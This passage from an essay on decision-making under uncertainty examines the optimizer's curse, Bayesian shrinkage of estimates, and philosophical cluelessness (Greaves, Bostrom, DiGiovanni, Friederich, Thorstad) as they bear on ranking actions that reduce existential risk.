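Lists that put the action with the highest estimate first introduce a further error, because that estimate tends to be too high. Suppose ten actions would each cut a risk by exactly 10%, and the estimates of their effects are right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 17.7%. With 300 actions, roughly the number of ideas that Rethink Priorities screened in about two minutes each, it will be about 24%. This happens even when nobody is biased or dishonest. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the "optimizer's curse" in 2006.

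The usual correction pulls each estimate towards a prior, meaning what one would have expected of such an action before estimating its effect:

corrected estimate = prior + w × (estimate − prior)

w = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of errors)

If the actions' true effects differ a lot and the estimates are precise, w is close to 1 and the formula barely changes the estimate. As the estimates get noisier, w falls towards 0 and the corrected estimate moves towards the prior. Suppose that true effects average 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that errors have the same standard deviation. Then w is 0.5. The highest of ten estimates will average about 20.9%, and the formula corrects it to about 15.4%, which is also the average true effect of the top-ranked action.

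The correction can also change the order when people know more about some actions than others, as in this example with the same prior.

| | Estimated cut | Standard deviation of error | w | Corrected cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative action | 20% | 10 points | 0.20 | 12.0% |
| Well-studied action | 16% | 3 points | 0.74 | 14.4% |

Asking more people reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. The median forecast of 77 forecasters still greatly overestimated how much language models would help novices, because most of them erred in the same direction. Estimating the error in the formula from how much experts disagree will therefore give too low a figure.

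Choosing the prior is the harder problem. In medicine, researchers can look up how hundreds of earlier treatments performed in trials. No such record exists for actions to reduce existential risk, so both the average effect and the spread are matters of opinion. Someone who believes a few actions are a hundred times better than the rest will choose a wide spread and hardly correct the top estimate.

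Whether an action appears to help can depend on the prior. If the average proposal does some good, the correction shrinks a promising estimate but never turns it into an estimate of harm. But if backfires are common enough that the average proposal raises the risk by 2%, an action with an estimated cut of 5% and a w of 0.2 has a corrected estimate of a 0.6% increase in risk.

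## Whether the total effect of an action can be known

Correcting an optimistic ranking requires a prior that allows for backfires nobody has thought of. In a story Max Daniel tells in reply to Rose, for example, building a seed bank today prevents a journalist's article that would have led a would-be astronaut to build two. Building the bank in this story is worse than doing nothing, which is a stronger objection than opportunity cost.

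Daniel tentatively concluded that "nothing is obviously good", at least if the bar for "obviously" is high and "good" means roughly maximising well-being over the long term. Daniel reasoned that every consequence counts, however it comes about. In Daniel's example, dying in a nuclear war that would not have happened without seed banks would be just as bad whether somebody had made bombs out of seeds or the seed banks had drawn effort away from disarmament.

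This seems right about which consequences matter, but it leaves open how much a mere possibility should count in a decision. Daniel's story has an opposite, in which the seed bank opens, a journalist writes an admiring article, and a reader sets up two more seed banks. If the two stories are equally likely, they cancel out.

### Simple cluelessness

Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, examines when this kind of cancelling is legitimate. She imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes the journeys of many other people. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a difference of seconds is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a result of the good deed, and these effects do not fade with time.

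Nor do they cancel in fact. Suppose an action has n unknown effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. For large n, the average size of the total, ignoring its sign, is about

0.8 × √n

With 10,000 such effects, the total is typically about 80 units in one direction or the other. If helping the old lady is worth one unit, the unknown effects will almost always outweigh it. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping her will turn out better than walking on.

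The effects do cancel in expectation. Helping her might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking on, and there is no reason to think either more likely. Greaves calls this "simple" cluelessness and thinks people can ignore it. She relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them.

The philosopher James Lenman rejects this principle, which can give contradictory probabilities. It gives a book from an unfamiliar shelf a one in two chance of being red if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a one in ten chance if they are ten colours. Greaves replies that people can often see which way of dividing the possibilities is natural. In Daniel's case, the natural comparison is between the story and its mirror image, so the journalist and the astronaut are no reason not to build a seed bank.

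### Complex cluelessness

Greaves thinks other cases are harder. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, quotes her three conditions for "complex" cluelessness about two actions:

- there are reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one would tend to be substantially better;
- there are also reasons to think that those of the other would;
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

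Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. Saving children may increase the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments are not symmetric, so the principle of indifference does not apply.

Friederich explains the difference by how easily a change in circumstances would break the link between cause and effect. A light switch works whatever the weather or the mood of the people in the room. A good deed leads to a particular child's birth only because of a huge number of coincidences. Fragile links like this usually produce simple cluelessness, while complex cluelessness usually comes from more robust links, which give people specific reasons to expect good or harm.

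A more robust version of Daniel's story relies on general tendencies in how donors behave. Donors often lose interest in a problem that somebody seems to have solved, but they also often imitate projects that succeed, and it is hard to say which tendency would be stronger after a new seed bank opened. The false-security objection to emergency food also depends on a general tendency, in this case in how leaders behave.

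Researchers can at least study tendencies. The charity evaluator GiveWell examined four ways bed nets might do harm, including insecticide resistance in mosquitoes and damage to local markets, and concluded that none was likely to outweigh the benefits. Researchers could similarly check whether donors gave less to other seed collections after the Svalbard vault opened.

The boundary between simple and complex cases is not sharp. Friederich points out that helping the old lady makes one more likely to befriend her later, so even in this simple case the probabilities are not exactly equal. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction fails altogether and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

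### Neither better nor worse than doing nothing

Suppose an action lowers existential risk by 0.5 percentage points if it works and raises it by 2 points if it backfires. If p is the chance that it backfires, the average effect in percentage points is

−0.5 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 2.5p − 0.5

The action lowers risk on average if p is below 20%. Suppose the evidence rules out values below 10% or above 30% but gives no reason to prefer any value in between. The last column of the table adds a safeguard that lowers the risk by a further 0.05 points whatever happens.

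| Chance of backfire | Effect of the action | Effect with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| 20% | 0 | −0.05 |
| 30% | +0.25 | +0.20 |

On this evidence, the action is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, and the two are not equally good either. If they were, adding the safeguard would make the action better than doing nothing, but even with the safeguard the effect could be good or bad.

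The safeguard is still worth adding because it helps at every value of p, so people can be clueless about whether to go ahead and still know how to do so more safely. They also do not always need an exact value of p to tell whether the action lowers risk. If the evidence put p between 5% and 15%, the action would lower risk throughout that range.

### Arguments that keep reversing

Bostrom, in the 2014 talk that contained his tentative verdicts, gave a reason to hold such verdicts loosely. He imagined a hiker who is working out an exact route by compass and then notices that the magnet has come loose. More careful readings are now useless, because the needle could be pointing anywhere. Bostrom calls a discovery that overturns a plan in this way a "crucial consideration". Sometimes several follow one another and point in opposite directions, as in his example of whether to fund nanotechnology,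 which is engineering at the scale of molecules:

1. Fund it, because it could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. Don't fund it, because armies or terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it, because somebody will develop it anyway, and responsible people should get there first.
4. Don't fund it, because responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare.
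5. Fund it, because nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way. A project that starts early has less knowledge to build on, so it takes longer and leaves more time to prepare.
6. Oppose funding, because superintelligent AI or worldwide surveillance might arrive first and remove the danger, and people will have to face the risks of those technologies anyway.
7. Don't oppose funding, because that would antagonise scientists who might otherwise agree to add safeguards.

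Bostrom saw no reason to think that the series ended there. To see what this does to confidence, suppose each further argument has a chance s of reversing the verdict, independently of the others. The chance that today's verdict still stands after k more arguments is

(1 + (1 − 2s)^k) / 2

With three more arguments to come, this is 76% if s is 10% and 53% if s is 30%. Today's verdict remains more likely than its opposite as long as s is below one half, but perhaps only slightly. Nobody knows the value of s. Bostrom used nanotechnology to illustrate the problem, so it may involve more reversals than a typical question.

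Bostrom suggests that reversals are rarer in ordinary life because billions of people have tried to live well and learned from the results. Nobody has had such feedback about the far future. In his most extreme example, a secretary in Oxford's computer science department saves everyone time by setting up a mailing list. He thinks the secretary may have made the world worse in expectation if the main effect is to bring advanced AI slightly sooner.

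### Outcomes nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, looks beyond arguments that people have already made, such as the seven about nanotechnology, to possibilities that nobody has thought of or that people can describe only vaguely. A gambler rolling a die can list all six possible results, but someone trying to improve the far future has an incomplete list, and an entry such as "AI takes over" covers outcomes of very different value. DiGiovanni calls this problem "unawareness" and argues that it leaves no precise expected value to calculate.

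In a 2026 post also called *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) sets out the argument in three premises:

- To prefer one action to another because of its consequences for everyone, people need reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, able to add up all the consequences, would rank it higher.
- If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason.
- Everybody's understanding of the consequences across the whole cosmos is that coarse.

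He concludes that impartial concern for consequences cannot justify preferring any action to any other. People may still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

A common reply is that unknown effects cancel out, as in simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni answers that discovering one new effect would change what people should expect of the rest, and so break the symmetry. But expecting to revise an estimate doesn't seem to make it wrong now. Astronomers knew that their estimate of the impact risk from asteroid 2024 YR4 would change as they learned more, and it was still the right estimate at the time.

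The considerations people have found may not be a fair sample of all those that exist. The essayist Brian Tomasik observed that nearly every known consideration counts against starting fights with strangers, and inferred that most unknown ones do too. *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* replies that common sense may make considerations against fighting easier to find. It adds that evolution never selected for judging the far future correctly, so people have little reason to trust their intuitions about it.

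Another objection, raised in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, is that no clear line separates problems that people understand well enough to trust a best guess from those on which they should suspend judgement. DiGiovanni draws the line where the answer starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details, but people may disagree about which choices are arbitrary.

The argument is also weaker against the narrower claim that an action reduces existential risk. DiGiovanni distinguishes being unaware of how good an outcome would be from being unaware of how well an action steers towards or away from it. Only steering matters for the narrower claim, and people sometimes understand it well. Engineers know how a push changes an asteroid's path, and they have tested this in space. People know much less about how a new safety method will change what AI companies build ten years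 later.

### Acting on a precise best guess

One response to cluelessness is to make the most reasonable numerical estimate and act on it. People can't avoid choosing, since doing nothing is also a choice, and a best guess always gives an answer. Defenders add that intuitions are worth following even if they are only slightly better than chance, for example if they are right 51% of the time.

The drawback is that whether to act may depend on a guess nobody can justify. In the example above, a person should act if they put the chance of a backfire at 19%, but not if they put it at 21%. No available evidence favors one estimate over the other. DiGiovanni stresses that he objects to the number because it is arbitrary, not because it is hard to find. Nobody knows whether their intuitions about existential risk are right 51% of the time or 49%, either, because almost none of these choices produces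 a result to check.

Defenders of precise guesses also sometimes understate how much work those guesses require. A best guess about an action's total effect has to include the strange and remote considerations, because leaving them out amounts to guessing that they add up to zero.

### Setting aside effects that nobody can assess

Another response is to ignore the effects one is clueless about and judge the action by the rest. This is close to how people usually make decisions, and it would let a government build a hotline without first predicting its effects over the next thousand years. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* similarly recommends beginning with the reasons for and against a particular action instead of estimating its effect on total welfare.

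If one sets aside unclear effects, the verdict on an action can depend on how one divides up its effects. Suppose a policy adds 2 percentage points of risk in one of two decades and removes 1 point in the other, but nobody can tell which decade is which. Someone who judges each decade separately will set aside both effects, because the policy might help or harm in either, and will find nothing wrong with it. Over the two decades together, however, the policy certainly adds 1 point of risk.

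Friederich's distinction is a less arbitrary way to divide effects. People can set aside those that depend on a long series of coincidences and keep those that would occur in many circumstances. This deals with the journalist and astronaut examples, but it doesn't resolve any case of complex cluelessness.

Setting effects aside can also change a person's goals. DiGiovanni thinks people who do this should arguably prioritize near-term problems, where they can assess more of the effects, so someone who began by wanting to protect humanity's distant future might end up funding bed nets.

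### Preferring actions with few intermediate steps

People can also choose actions whose success depends on few intermediate steps. The formula for reversing arguments applies here too. If each step has an independent 10% chance of switching the plan's effect between help and harm, a two-step plan has an 82% chance of helping and a six-step plan has a 63% chance.

Friederich describes how research on reflective particles could help cool the planet in about six steps. Scientists learn whether the method is feasible, tell policymakers and help draw up plans, which governments then carry out. The particles then have to reflect enough sunlight, and temperatures have to fall. But once policymakers see the method as a real option, they may try less hard to cut emissions, and the planet could end up warmer. The particles would also change rainfall.

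Even publicity for the method could help or harm. *What consequences?* suggests that publicity might lead to an international agreement on the method's use, or show small countries that they could cool the planet on their own for tens of billions of dollars. Secret research would avoid the publicity, but it could leak.

According to Friederich, Greaves responds to complex cluelessness by recommending actions that aim at the far future from the start, such as reducing extinction risk, because she thinks long-term effects matter most anyway. Friederich argues that this can make the problem worse. Researchers can examine a malaria charity's record for side effects, but work on existential risk has no comparable record and usually has to pass through governments, markets or rival laboratories before it achieves anything. Even a small trial of solar geoengineering particles, for example, might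 weaken support for cutting emissions.

Friederich doubts that there are many "no regrets" actions against existential risk. Even replacing fossil fuels with solar and wind power may not be one, because its effects depend on how governments do it. Subsidies for a few popular technologies may cut emissions quickly but make the last emissions very expensive to eliminate. Friederich still considers it defensible to focus on the long term if this century is unusually dangerous, but does not think this avoids cluelessness about an action's total effect.

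Choosing only actions with short causal chains may mean addressing only small dangers. An asteroid survey, for example, involves few steps but removes almost none of the total risk. An action with a short chain can also have side effects through longer ones. Emergency food only has to keep people alive to succeed, but it might also influence a leader's decision whether to go to war.

### Building the capacity to decide later

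Bostrom's advice includes avoiding hasty and irrevocable acts, paying for more analysis and helping civilisation become better at deliberating. He also advises people to change their plans less than a striking new argument seems to require, because another such argument may soon follow.

In the earlier example, suppose a study could reveal the true chance of a backfire before anyone had to act. If the chance was 10%, people would act and lower the risk by 0.25 points. If it was 30%, they would do nothing and the risk would stay the same. Unlike acting without the study, studying first is never worse than doing nothing.

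This depends on the study being harmless. If publishing it raised the risk by 0.05 points, perhaps by describing a weapon, the effect of studying first could be anywhere from −0.20 to +0.05, and people would again not know whether they were reducing the risk or raising it. Waiting also fails if the chance to act passes before the study is finished, as it may with a technology that companies are developing quickly.

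Some people defend reducing existential risk as a way to keep options open, since survivors can decide later what to do with the future. *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* lists what this assumes. The survivors must be more confident than people are now about whether survival is good, and they must be right. The benefit if survival turns out to be good must exceed the harm if it turns out to be bad. Greater powers could also serve bad ends, so Bostrom puts more weight on how people are inclined to use their powers than on the powers themselves. He admits that a new crucial consideration might overturn even this advice.

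### Risks in later centuries

An action can clearly lower risk now and still do little for humanity's long-run chances. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes the risk in a single period from the cumulative risk over many. If the risk is r in each of N centuries, the chance of surviving them all is

(1 − r)^N

If existential risk is 20% a century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is about 10.7%. An action that cuts the first century's risk to 19% raises that chance by only 0.13 percentage points, but would raise it by a full point if there were no risk in later centuries. The table starts from a 20% risk in the first century and varies the risk in the nine that follow.

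| Risk in each later century | Chance of surviving ten centuries | Gain from cutting the first century's risk by one point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 73% | 0.91 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.63 |
| 20% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

Later risks shrink the gain, but they cannot turn it into a loss unless the action also changes them. If the action only moved one percentage point of risk from the first century to the second, the chance of surviving both would fall from 64% to 63.99%.

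Pessimism about future risk weakens the case for reducing risk today. Thorstad points out that arguments for the enormous value of such work usually need what he calls the Time of Perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will soon become very low and stay there. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving another billion years, the average risk could be no more than about 2 in a million per century.

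Thorstad also draws a lesson about cluelessness from earlier estimates of the value of reducing existential risk. These estimates overlooked later risks and the likely size of future populations, both of which can change the result by orders of magnitude. If researchers missed these factors, they have probably missed others.

### Lower risk and a better world

Whether lower existential risk makes the world better depends on what happens if humanity survives. Bostrom accepts that his rule of minimising existential risk could give the wrong answer if some futures would be far worse than extinction. It might then be right to accept slightly more existential risk to avoid them.

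*An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* lists many of the unknowns. People might stop farming animals that live in misery, or they might spread wild animals and their suffering to other planets. Computer programs might become able to suffer. If humanity died out, another civilisation might eventually take its place and do better or worse. A person could be certain that an action lowers existential risk and still be unsure about these questions.

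The preprint *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) considers what follows if people know nothing about whether the far future will be good or bad. It gives both possibilities equal weight, so the far future's expected value is zero. Its main evidence is that forecasts in many fields become unreliable within decades. But unreliable forecasts do not show that good and bad futures are equally likely. People generally try to make their own lives better, which is a reason for optimism, while their treatment of farmed animals is a reason for pessimism. Like the arguments about population, these reasons are not symmetrical, so this looks like complex cluelessness, and an expected value of exactly zero is hard to justify.

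Even at zero, preventing extinction would save the people it would kill, about 80 million on average for each percentage point cut from this year's risk. On that basis, reducing existential risk competes with other ways of saving lives, and *Axiological Cluelessness* finds that some global health charities save lives at a lower cost.
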